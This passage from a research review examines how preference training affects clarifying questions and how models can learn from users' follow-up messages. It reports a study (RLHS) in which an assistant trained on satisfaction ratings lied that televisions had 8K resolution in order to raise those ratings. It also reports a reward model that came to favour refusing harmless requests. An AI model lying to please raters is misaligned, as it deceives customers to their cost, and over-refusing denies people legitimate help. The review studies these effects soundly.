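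Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain a grounding act. The rates they publish for the three collections give an average of about 73%, and the gap varied a lot. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did (11.6% of messages compared with 12.0%). In the support and persuasion conversations, it never asked a clarifying question, though the humans rarely did either.

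The table shows the results for emotional support, which the researchers studied most closely. The first number in each cell is the percentage of messages that contained the act. The second is the model's agreement with the human supporters on when to use the act, measured by Cohen's kappa. The first row gives the kappa between two people.

| Who wrote the supporter's messages | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
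|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9 / 0.36 | 12.9 / 0.30 | 3.1 / 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8 / 0.12 | 1.1 / 0.03 | 0.0 / 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3 / 0.11 | 1.2 / 0.11 | 0.4 / −0.01 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 20.0 / 0.18 | 12.1 / 0.27 | 0.5 / 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT and DPO | 16.0 / 0.15 | 19.1 / 0.19 | 0.9 / 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 with instructions to ask | 42.3 / 0.26 | 2.5 / 0.05 | 1.2 / −0.02 |

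The first row shows that two people agreed only moderately on when to use each act, so a model that judged the timing as well as a person would score about 0.3 to 0.5, not 1.

The acknowledgement figures exaggerate the gap. GPT-3.5 began its reply about the new job by saying that it understood why the person felt down, but this didn't count as an acknowledgement because the message went on to do other things. Models that write long messages will rarely produce one that only acknowledges what the person said.

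### SFT, DPO and the missing questions

OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its models to show which stage of training caused the gap, so the researchers trained Mistral 7B, an open base model. They saved ten versions during SFT and ten during DPO, and repeated the simulation with each. More SFT had no detectable effect on agreement with the human supporters. During DPO, agreement fell as training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions.

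A correlation of −0.89 means the decline was steady, but not necessarily large. In the table, agreement falls from 0.27 to 0.19 on acknowledgements and from 0.18 to 0.15 on follow-up questions, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The researchers also started DPO from the SFT version with the highest agreement, so some drop would be likely by chance, though chance alone wouldn't explain a steady decline across ten versions.

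DPO made Mistral use follow-up questions less often, but acknowledgements and clarifying questions more often. The clearest result for this model is therefore that DPO made its grounding acts less well timed.

The comparisons used to train Mistral were synthetic, so a model's preferences, rather than people's, could have caused the problem. To check this, Shaikh and colleagues tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human feedback, including Bai and colleagues' data. Agreement fell by an average of 39% after reinforcement learning and 42.5% after DPO, and the models used grounding acts 7% and 12% less often, respectively. Training on human judgements, some of them from live conversations, therefore didn't prevent the decline.

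The training data suggest a cause. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset, 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the count includes every question, even those that only offer further help. Some answers may also have been preferred because they were more complete, which would leave less to ask about. Training on a version of the dataset in which preferred and rejected answers contained questions equally often would show whether this difference is the cause, but the researchers didn't try this.

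### Telling a model to ask

If preference training only makes models reluctant to ask questions, an instruction to ask might fix that. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions when necessary, keep the conversation going with follow-up questions, and show empathy through acknowledgements. It then asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, 1.5 times the rate of the human supporters.

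The researchers conclude that the instruction made the model ask too often without teaching it when to ask. This is clearest for clarifying questions, where the model's timing was slightly worse than chance. For follow-up questions, the instruction helped more than this conclusion implies, since agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.26.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models can often recognize an ambiguous request but don't ask about it. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a role that different actresses took in 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models recognized the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, often 60% to 80% of the time, but the models nearly always gave an answer when asked for one. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

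Su and Cardie blame training that rewards direct answers, but they didn't test this. The models may also have been worse at recognizing ambiguity than the paper's title implies. Most of them called many clear questions ambiguous too, so part of their success came from a tendency to say "ambiguous". When the researchers wanted an answer, they asked the models to answer directly, which discourages them from asking questions.

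The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten models in longer conversations and reports the same tendency to answer too early. Their decisions also got worse as the conversation went on. Neither study shows that a model should ask for clarification whenever a request is ambiguous, and the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ rarely asked for it either.

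### When a question is worth asking

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, includes the request "Where is the City-County Building?" The user means the one in Salt Lake City but hasn't said so. Suppose there are only two cities with such a building, and a share $p$ of the people who send this request mean the likelier one. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Asking which city they mean always leads to the correct answer but costs $c$ in time and annoyance. The expected values are

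$$V_{\text{answer}} = p, \qquad V_{\text{ask}} = 1 - c$$

so asking is better when $p < 1 - c$. If 70% of people mean Salt Lake City and a question costs 0.1, asking is worth 0.9 and answering 0.7. If the question costs 0.4, perhaps because the person is driving, asking is worth only 0.6 and the model should guess. With two readings $p$ is at least one half, so a question that costs more than 0.5 is never worthwhile.

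Suppose ten annotators compare "It's in Salt Lake City" with "Which city do you mean?", and seven of them have Salt Lake City in mind. Those seven choose the direct answer because it is the one they want. It wins the majority whatever the other three prefer, and a reward model trained on these choices will give it the higher score. The same happens whenever $p$ is above one half, so with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, the majority favours the wrong response for every $p$ between 0.5 and 0.9.

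Letting the annotators see the next turn doesn't necessarily solve this. The seven would still prefer the direct answer, because it avoids a penalty of 0.1, and the three who meant the other city would prefer the question by 0.9. The vote would be seven to three for answering, even though asking is better on average. A vote records which response each person prefers but not by how much, so the method also has to add up what each person gains or loses.

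The calculation assumes that the model always answers correctly once it knows what the user means. If it does so only with probability $a$, answering directly is worth $pa$ and asking is worth $a - c$, so asking is better when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{a}$$

With $c$ at 0.1, a model that is always right should ask whenever $p$ is below 0.9. The threshold falls to 0.75 for a model that is right 40% of the time and to 0.5 for one that is right 20% of the time, so with two readings, asking is never worthwhile for the last model. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) found that this limit matters in practice. SFT quickly taught their models when to ask, but the final answers were much less accurate than those decisions, so a model can learn to ask for information that it can't yet use.

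### Judging a response by what follows

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed a way to correct how annotators compare answers. Annotators reply to each clarifying question, see the model's next answer, and judge the question by whether that answer is the one they wanted. The method then ranks each response by the share of annotators who end up with the right answer. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer ranks higher.

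In the City-County Building example, the question scores 100% and the direct answer 70%, so the question wins. This avoids the problem with counting votes. But the tie rule treats being asked a question as almost no inconvenience, so a question would win even if it helped only one person in a hundred.

The experiments used simulated annotators. Each request came from a dataset that lists the possible answers, and the researchers created one simulated user for each answer. A request with two possible answers therefore had two users of equal weight, even if nearly everyone who sends it means the same thing. In effect, $p$ was always one half for such requests, so the models couldn't learn from these labels that one reading is more common.

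The researchers trained three base models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows their F1 scores, out of 100, on 1,960 test questions. F1 combines the share of expected answers that a model gives with the share of its answers that are correct.

| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly, SFT | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, SFT | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
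| Always asks, DPO on an ordinary reward model's choices | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO on the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decides whether to ask, SFT | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Decides whether to ask, DPO on the later answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging questions by the later answer gave scores about four to six points higher than using an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons of single responses. Part of this advantage may come from the datasets' correct answers, which the new method used to label the comparisons and the ordinary reward model did not have. A fairer test would use the correct answers in both methods and the later turn in only one.

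The simulated users also knew more than real ones would. GPT-4 played the user in the tests and could see the answer the user was supposed to be looking for. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can hint at the answer without stating it. A real person who asks where a building is can say which city they mean, but can't give hints about an address they don't know. Such hints may be why asking questions helped even when a request had only one reading. On those requests, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first.

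In the last two rows of the table, the models had to choose between answering and asking, which is closer to what an assistant has to do. DPO improved all three models here, but their choices were only slightly better than random ones. Llama 2 answered 44% of requests directly and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the researchers picked the 44% at random. Its choices matched human labels of which requests were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The method therefore seems better at teaching a model what to ask than when to ask.

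A later paper, *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), trains models with a reward for a correct final answer and, only if the answer is correct, a further reward for asking few, useful questions. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) also trains directly on rewards, in conversations that can include clarifying questions. It reports large gains over SFT and DPO, which it attributes to those methods losing information by optimizing rewards only indirectly. The seven-to-three vote loses information in a similar way.

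### Comparing whole conversations

Looking one turn ahead is enough for a question about a building, but the outcome of a lesson or a negotiation can depend on choices made much earlier. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, therefore compare complete conversations. Their example is a seller who opens with a very high price, which looks like a mistake on its own but may be part of a successful strategy.

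Their method, called MTPO, looks for a model whose conversations hold up against those of any other model:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a judge prefers a conversation with model $\pi$ to one with model $\pi'$. This goal still makes sense when preferences are circular, as when people prefer lesson A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores could represent those preferences, because A would need a higher score than itself. In training, the model holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates which is better. Estimating how well a conversation is likely to end from each point in it helps identify which messages made the difference.

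The researchers tested this with simulated lessons in which a teacher model explained a topic to a student model. The students learned in different ways, such as through discussion or hands-on activities, and the teacher had to discover how each one learned. Gemini Ultra, Google's most capable model at the time, judged which of two lessons was better.

A smaller model acting as judge preferred the teacher trained on ordinary comparisons of single messages to the SFT teacher 84% of the time. It preferred a teacher trained on whole conversations to the one trained on single messages 60% of the time when the training used a reward model, and 65% when it used the best version of MTPO. These figures rose to 82% and over 90% when Gemini Ultra judged lessons by a larger teacher with three billion parameters.

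Another result complicates the case for looking ahead. In one version of the single-message comparisons, the judge saw how the lesson ended after each of the two messages, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues propose. Reinforcement learning on these judgements brought no improvement. The resulting teacher won 48.5% of comparisons with a teacher whose judge had only guessed at each message's effect. Shani and colleagues suggest that such judgements go out of date because they show what happened when the old model continued the conversation. Once training changes the model, the lesson may end differently after the same message.

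The students and judges in these lessons were all models. Shani and colleagues say their goal in this test was to match Gemini's preferences. The experiment is good evidence that the method can optimize for a judgement about a whole conversation, but weak evidence that it would help people learn more.

Collecting such judgements from people would also be expensive. An annotator has to read two ten-turn lessons to make one choice between them, while Bai and colleagues' workers made about four choices in a single conversation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) says that comparisons of long conversations are often impractical to collect, and trains on logged conversations instead. REFUEL, a method described in *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), uses pairs of conversations that are identical up to some turn and then diverge. The difference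 in their final scores estimates how much the choice at that turn mattered.

### Satisfied users who later regret it

Even a person who sees the whole conversation can misjudge it, because the consequences may come later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated shop assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought a product without a required feature got −1. For a suitable product, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest cost $400 got 0.8.

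When training used ratings from the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions had. The trained assistant claimed that two of them did. The customer could not check this before buying, so the lie improved the rating.

The researchers then simulated the purchase, showed the judge what the customer had received, and only then asked for a rating. An assistant trained on these later ratings admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution, and utility and satisfaction both rose. A model again played the customer and the judge during training, but the researchers also tested the assistants with people in an online study. The participants made better purchases with the assistant trained on later ratings and were more satisfied with it.

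## Experiments that train on users' follow-up messages

Unlike annotators and simulated customers, users of chat assistants react to answers without being asked. For example, a user who wanted a plot might complain about its y-axis, identifying the fault. Researchers have found several ways to train on such messages, but it is less clear how much the users' words contribute to the results.

### Four uses of one complaint

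Take the plot example again. The user asks for a plot ($o_0$), gets one without axis labels ($y_1$) and complains ($o_1$).

Training the model to predict the complaint, as SFT without a mask does, improves $y_1$ only indirectly, if at all.

Another option is to have a classifier, usually another language model, read all three messages and label $y_1$ as bad. Training then either makes $y_1$ less probable or fits a reward model to many such labels. The label doesn't include the reason for the complaint, so training penalizes the parts of the plot that were right as well as the omission.

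Rewriting the first answer keeps the reason given in the user's follow-up. A model receives $o_0$, $y_1$ and $o_1$ and writes the answer that should have come first, a labelled plot $y_1'$. The developer then trains on $o_0$ followed by $y_1'$ with SFT, or uses DPO with $y_1'$ as the preferred answer and $y_1$ as the rejected one. The log may already contain a corrected plot, $y_2$, but that message might open with an apology, which would make no sense in a first answer.

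The fourth method doesn't require a new answer. The model computes the probability of each token in $y_1$ twice, once from the request alone and once with the complaint added to the prompt. Training then lowers the probability of each token that the complaint made less likely.

The last three methods all try to improve $y_1$, and the model won't have a complaint to read when the next person asks for a plot. Most people want labelled axes, so adding them unprompted is a good habit. But if the user had written "make the line red", a model trained on the rewritten answer would learn to draw red lines for people who never asked for them. This resembles the problem Ortega and colleagues describe, because whoever writes the new answer knows something the model won't know when it answers.

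People who complain are also an unrepresentative sample of users. Suppose 100 people ask for a summary and get a short one. Ninety are happy and leave, and ten ask for more detail. Rewriting the ten answers that drew complaints produces only long summaries, so a model trained on them could get worse for the other ninety people.

### Learning from a teacher's reply

Researchers were training models to predict reactions before today's chat assistants existed. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) trained a model to answer questions by having it predict a teacher's responses to the answers. In one task, a short story describes where Mary and John went, and a program playing the teacher asks where Mary is. The learner says "bedroom" and the teacher replies, "No, the answer is kitchen." The learner's answers in the training data came from a fixed rule that was right 50%, 10% or 1%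 of the time, so imitating all of them would have taught the model many mistakes.

Weston's model reads the story and the question and gives each possible answer $c_i$ a weight $p_i$. It then predicts the teacher's reply from the sum

$$\sum_i p_i\,\big(v_i + \beta\,[a = c_i]\big)$$

Here $v_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the answer $c_i$. The bracket is 1 for the answer $a$ that the learner gave and 0 for the others, so $\beta$, another list of numbers, marks that answer. Suppose the model puts nearly all its weight on "kitchen". The mark appears in the sum if the learner said "kitchen" and almost vanishes if the learner said "bedroom", so the model can use it to predict whether the teacher will say "yes" or "no". Weights that pick out the right answer therefore make the teacher's reply easier to predict, and the model can use the same weights to answer questions itself.

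In some conditions, the model learned to answer correctly without any reward for right answers. The task was much easier than real conversation because the teacher used stock replies and the questions had definite answers. Weston's model also had a built-in link between predicting the teacher's reply and choosing an answer. A chat model trained on users' turns uses the same parameters to predict replies and choose answers, but it can still learn to write users' complaints without getting better at avoiding them.

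The chatbot in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* learned from people instead of a program, by making small talk with paid workers. If a worker seemed satisfied, the chatbot saved the worker's message as an example of what to say at that point in a conversation. Otherwise it asked for a better reply and later trained to predict the worker's suggestion. In a sample of 200 suggestions, 53% were replies the chatbot could have used word for word. Others contained a possible reply, described one or offered several options.

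The researchers started with about 131,000 training examples from conversations between people, and added 60,000 saved messages and 60,000 suggestions. Adding either set made the chatbot better at choosing replies, and adding both helped most, no matter how many of the original examples the researchers used. Training on the chatbot's own messages made it worse.

Copying the other party works in small talk because both sides do the same thing. A user who asks an assistant for a plot doesn't show how to draw one, so the saved messages would be less useful for training an assistant. The suggestions would still be useful, but a chatbot gets them only by interrupting people to ask.

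### Labelling answers as good or bad

A chat log usually contains only one answer to each request, whereas DPO needs two. KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model on single answers, each labeled good or bad. Applied to chat logs, it raises the probability of answers that users praised and lowers the probability of answers they complained about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used KTO on the feedback they had extracted from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

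Liu and colleagues tried the same approach with two older open models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 fairly short questions with follow-ups, and on 500 requests from WildBench, which are longer, more complex and come from real users. GPT-4 was the judge in both tests.

KTO barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score, which stayed at 6.09 with feedback from LMSYS and rose to 6.15 with feedback from WildChat. Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS and 24.3 with WildChat. Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 3.09 to 3.88 with LMSYS and 5.08 with WildChat, and its WildBench score rose from −19.0 to −18.8 with LMSYS and 11.7 with WildChat. Mistral's initial scores were so low that it may mainly have learned to answer like an assistant.

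Wrong labels could explain part of the disappointing result. When Liu and colleagues tested their classifier on whole conversations, only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback actually contained feedback. Even a correct label gives little information about a long answer with one fault.

### A reward model trained on reactions

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used finer labels and trained a reward model on them. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sort users' follow-up messages in WildChat into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, unclear, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. They dropped answers whose reception remained unclear and numbered the other levels from 1 to 4. This left 186,000 answers with a score. The unlabelled plot would probably get a 2, because the user pointed out that something was missing.

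For an answer $y$ in context $x$, the reward model estimates three probabilities: that the score $s$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbf{1}(s>k)\log P(s>k \mid x,y) + \mathbf{1}(s\le k)\log\big(1-P(s>k \mid x,y)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives the unlabelled plot probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. With a true score of 2, the loss is $-\log 0.9 - \log 0.6 - \log 0.9 \approx 0.72$. The reward is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, here 2.4.

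These scores have a fixed meaning across requests, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, where only differences matter. On 948 held-out answers from WildChat, Peng and colleagues' model distinguished well-received answers from badly received ones better than ordinary reward models did. However, the test labels came from much the same procedure as the training labels, which gave their model an advantage.

On standard tests, where a reward model has to pick the better of several answers, the results were less one-sided. All figures are percentages.

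| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard | PPE, human preferences | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward 8B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Athene 8B | 84.8 | 51.4 | 64.6 | 62.0 | 70.1 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

WildReward did best on the hard part of RM-Bench, where an attractive style can hide a worse answer, and on the correctness part of PPE. Peng and colleagues attribute this to users complaining about answers that are long but wrong. But WildReward was not the best at predicting people's preferences, though one might expect training on their reactions to help most with that. It also started from Qwen3, a newer base model than the others used, which could account for some of its lead.

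Not all of WildReward's labels came from users. If a follow-up message was unclear, the instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the answer itself and label it positive if it was good or a rejection if it was bad. The researchers also labeled some unclear cases positive because the user had praised another answer on a similar topic within two turns, which added about 12,000 examples. They read 20 of these cases and agreed with 90% of the labels. WildReward therefore learned partly from users and partly from another model's judgments, and the experiments don't separate the two.

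Some users complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request, so the researchers used gpt-oss-120b to find such cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. With these corrections, the smaller, four-billion-parameter version of WildReward ranked a proper refusal above a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5% without them. However, it also ranked refusals of harmless requests too highly more often. The share of cases in which it ranked the helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

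Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 20,000 new requests. Llama wrote eight answers to each, WildReward scored them, and the researchers used DPO to train Llama on the best and worst. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons, scored the answers. The largest gains were on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests judged by GPT-4o-mini. When Llama wrote all the answers before training instead of during it, the average rose only to 58.6. Online training also did better in Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiments.

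### Rewriting with a stronger model

A reward model can score new answers, but it still receives the complaint only as a number. Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints helps. They took answers that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one based on the request, the original answer and the complaint, and the other based only on the request. Any advantage of the first would have to come from the original answer and the complaint, not from GPT-4o-mini being a better model.

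Before training, the researchers compared these rewrites using a reward model. On LMSYS requests, the rewrite that used the complaint beat the original answer 89% of the time, and the one written from scratch beat it 81% of the time. But when the two rewrites were compared with each other, the one that used the complaint won 48% of the time, even though the reward model was given the complaint. When the reward model was given only the request, that share fell to 19%. On WildChat, the rewrite that used the complaint beat the one written from scratch 44% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint and 9% when it was given only the request.

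The drop when the complaint is hidden suggests that many rewrites met wishes the original request didn't express, such as a wish for a red line. These rewrites may be what the users wanted, but they are poor training examples for a model that will see only the request.

The assistants' own second attempts were an unreliable alternative. When the reward model could see the complaint, it preferred the second attempt ($y_2$) to the first ($y_1$) 58% of the time on LMSYS and 74% on WildChat, so a training set of second attempts would include many that failed to fix the problem.

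Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Vicuna and Mistral on 20,000 rewrites at a time. "Random" means they chose the requests regardless of the user's reaction.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random, from scratch | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complaints, from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
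| LMSYS, complaints, using the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, random, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, complaints, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, whichever requests the researchers used. Focusing on requests that had led to complaints raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench but not Mistral's, and it did not raise scores on WildBench.

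Using the complaint raised three of the four MT-Bench scores and left the fourth practically unchanged, but it lowered all four WildBench scores, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. GPT-4 judged all the answers. The researchers averaged the scores over five training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger differences.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the requests. WildBench requests average about 500 tokens, compared with about 90 in MT-Bench, and usually spell out what the user wants. Training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may help with a short request but lead the model away from detailed instructions. Some of the rewrites may also have been worse because the rewriting model had to read a flawed answer first. Laban and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on earlier attempts.

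### Rewriting with the same model

Jin and colleagues had more success with rewrites. They kept users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When a user had asked for a change, the model revised its answer, under instructions not to mention the feedback or make the answer much longer unless the user wanted that. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite to its first answer.

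The researchers also summarized each user's preferences from past conversations in a "persona" of up to five points. During training, they gave the model the persona along with the conversation. This partly solves the red-line problem, because the model can learn to draw red lines for users whose personas include that preference without drawing them for everyone else.

The second method also uses requests that received no feedback. Llama writes 64 answers to each request, and a reward model scores them given the user's persona. DPO then trains the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. A user's complaint in one conversation can therefore affect how the model learns to answer that user's other requests.

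To test the models, Jin and colleagues took 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations each and set aside each user's last five conversations. OpenAI's o3 compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones, judging either only how well they fit the persona or their overall quality as the user might see it. The first three columns give the percentage of comparisons each model won when its prompt did not include the persona. GPT-4 Turbo judges the two general tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard.

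| Training | Fit with persona | Overall, first answers | Overall, later answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 52.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites using feedback | 54.6 | 57.0 | 49.9 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| General reward model | 52.7 | 50.6 | 46.8 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with persona | 61.0 | 50.3 | 51.7 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

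Comparing the two kinds of rewrite shows how much the feedback added. Over all answers, the untrained model won 32.5% of comparisons, the model trained on rewrites written from scratch won 46.3%, and the model trained on rewrites that used feedback won 52.0%. The feedback therefore accounts for about 6 of the nearly 20 percentage points gained. For first answers, it added almost 10 points. This is some of the best evidence so far that a complaint from one conversation can improve the first answer in another.

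On the two general tests, however, using the feedback added about one point or less. Personas also made little difference, which is unsurprising because these tests don't involve a particular user.

The judging may also favour Jin and colleagues' methods. The o3 judge assessed answers against a persona written under the same instructions as in training, so a model could score well by fitting that kind of summary, even if the real person would have wanted something else. Ten people also compared 50 answers each. They preferred the model trained on rewrites to the untrained Llama 72.6% of the time, and the model trained with persona-based rewards 74.0% of the time. But they were not the original users, and they didn't compare the two kinds of rewrite, so their judgements don't show what the feedback itself contributed.

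Another experiment used correct answers instead of a judge. The researchers took 10,000 faulty solutions to maths problems and wrote simulated user messages that pointed out the first wrong step, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Training on the resulting rewrites raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had located the errors, and few ordinary users could do so as reliably. The researchers report no version trained on rewrites from scratch for this experiment, so practice at solving the problems again may explain part of the gain.

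### Filtering and the choice of loss

Jin and colleagues' results depended heavily on discarding bad rewrites. They removed every rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer. They also removed pairs in which the original answer was short or scored very badly, or in which the two scores were far apart, because these can signal an unclear request. In their ablation, training on filtered rewrites improved results by 23.4 points on WildChat conversations and 17.7 points on the general tests, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without filtering.

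One reason for this difference may be that the users had never seen Llama's answers. If Llama had already labelled the y-axis, the complaint about ChatGPT's plot would not apply, and the rewrite might only make Llama's plot worse. The filter can catch such cases, but its reward model was trained on annotators' judgements and brings in their preferences, so the full gain doesn't come from users' messages alone.

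DPO also did better than SFT trained on the same preferred answers, for both of Jin and colleagues' methods and both kinds of test. They attribute this to SFT showing the model only the better answer. In the plot example, SFT on $y_1'$ spreads its effect over every token of the labelled plot, including the many that $y_1$ already had right. DPO compares the two plots directly, so the missing label matters more relative to what the plots share.

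Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. Peng and colleagues found the same when they compared datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. A developer would therefore probably learn less from logging a few heavy users than from collecting a little data from many people.

### Why the two rewriting studies disagree

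Liu and colleagues' mixed results and Jin and colleagues' gains come from quite different experiments.

| Difference | Liu and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who rewrites | GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the ones in training | The model in training |
| Answer before the rewrite | The one the user saw | A new one the user never saw |
| Quality filter on rewrites | None reported | Reward model and other checks |
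| Training | SFT on the rewrite | DPO, with the first answer as the rejected one |
| Information about the user | None beyond the conversation | Persona from past conversations |
| Tests | MT-Bench and WildBench | Held-out WildChat conversations, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard |
| Judge | GPT-4 | o3 and GPT-4 Turbo, with a small human study |

How much a user's complaint can improve a rewritten answer depends on which model does the rewriting. GPT-4o-mini writes much better answers than Vicuna even without seeing the complaint, so it may already fix a fault such as unlabeled axes. A model that rewrites its own answer without the complaint will probably make similar mistakes again, so the complaint is more likely to add something new.

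Filtering and the choice of loss probably matter as well. Liu and colleagues report no quality filter and used SFT. Jin and colleagues got much weaker results without their filter and worse results with SFT, so their method might have done little better under conditions closer to those in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

The choice of benchmarks explains some of the apparent conflict. On general tests, both studies found that using the complaint brought little or no consistent benefit over rewriting from scratch. The clear advantage that Jin and colleagues found was in conversations with WildChat users, when the judge had a description of what each user liked. Complaints may contain more information about what particular people want than about what makes an answer good in general.

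None of this shows which difference matters most, because the two studies differ in so many ways. A direct test would train the same model on the same complaints and vary the rewriter, the filter and the loss one at a time. It would also need to include both detailed requests like those in WildBench and later conversations with the same users.

### Comparing probabilities with and without the complaint

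Kleine Buening and colleagues train without rewrites, using a method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). It relies on the fact that a model can often improve an answer once it knows how the user reacted. They add the user's follow-up message to the original request, with a note that this is a future message to use as guidance. The model then recomputes the probability of each token in the old answer.

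For the $i$-th token $z_i$ of the answer, given context $x$ and follow-up message $o$, the training signal is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_i \mid x, o, z_{<i})}{\pi_\theta(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})}$$

Training makes a token more probable if its signal is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose the code for the unlabelled plot draws the sales curve and immediately displays the figure. The model gives the display command a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.1 with it, because a command for the label should come first. The signal is $\log(0.1/0.6) \approx -1.8$. For the code that loads the sales data, the probability might be 0.9 in both cases, which gives a signal of zero. Training then changes the step where the label was missing and not the rest, whereas a rating of "bad" would make the whole answer less probable.

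The same method can be written as a loss that brings the ordinary model closer to the model that has seen the follow-up message:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z_{<i}) \,\Big\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, z_{<i})\Big)$$

The bar means that training treats the second distribution as fixed at each step. The two versions give the same update on average if the model wrote the answer itself. But the logged answers in the main experiments came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the researchers used the formula as an approximation.

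Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue theoretically that SDPO increases the user's hidden reward. Their argument assumes that users tend to send the messages that bring them the most reward, and that the model updates on a follow-up message according to Bayes' rule. The average signal for a whole answer then equals the answer's reward minus a second term, $\log Z(x,y)$. The researchers call these assumptions idealized. A more specific problem is that the second term depends on the answer, so, unlike the extra term in DPO, it doesn't cancel when one compares two answers.

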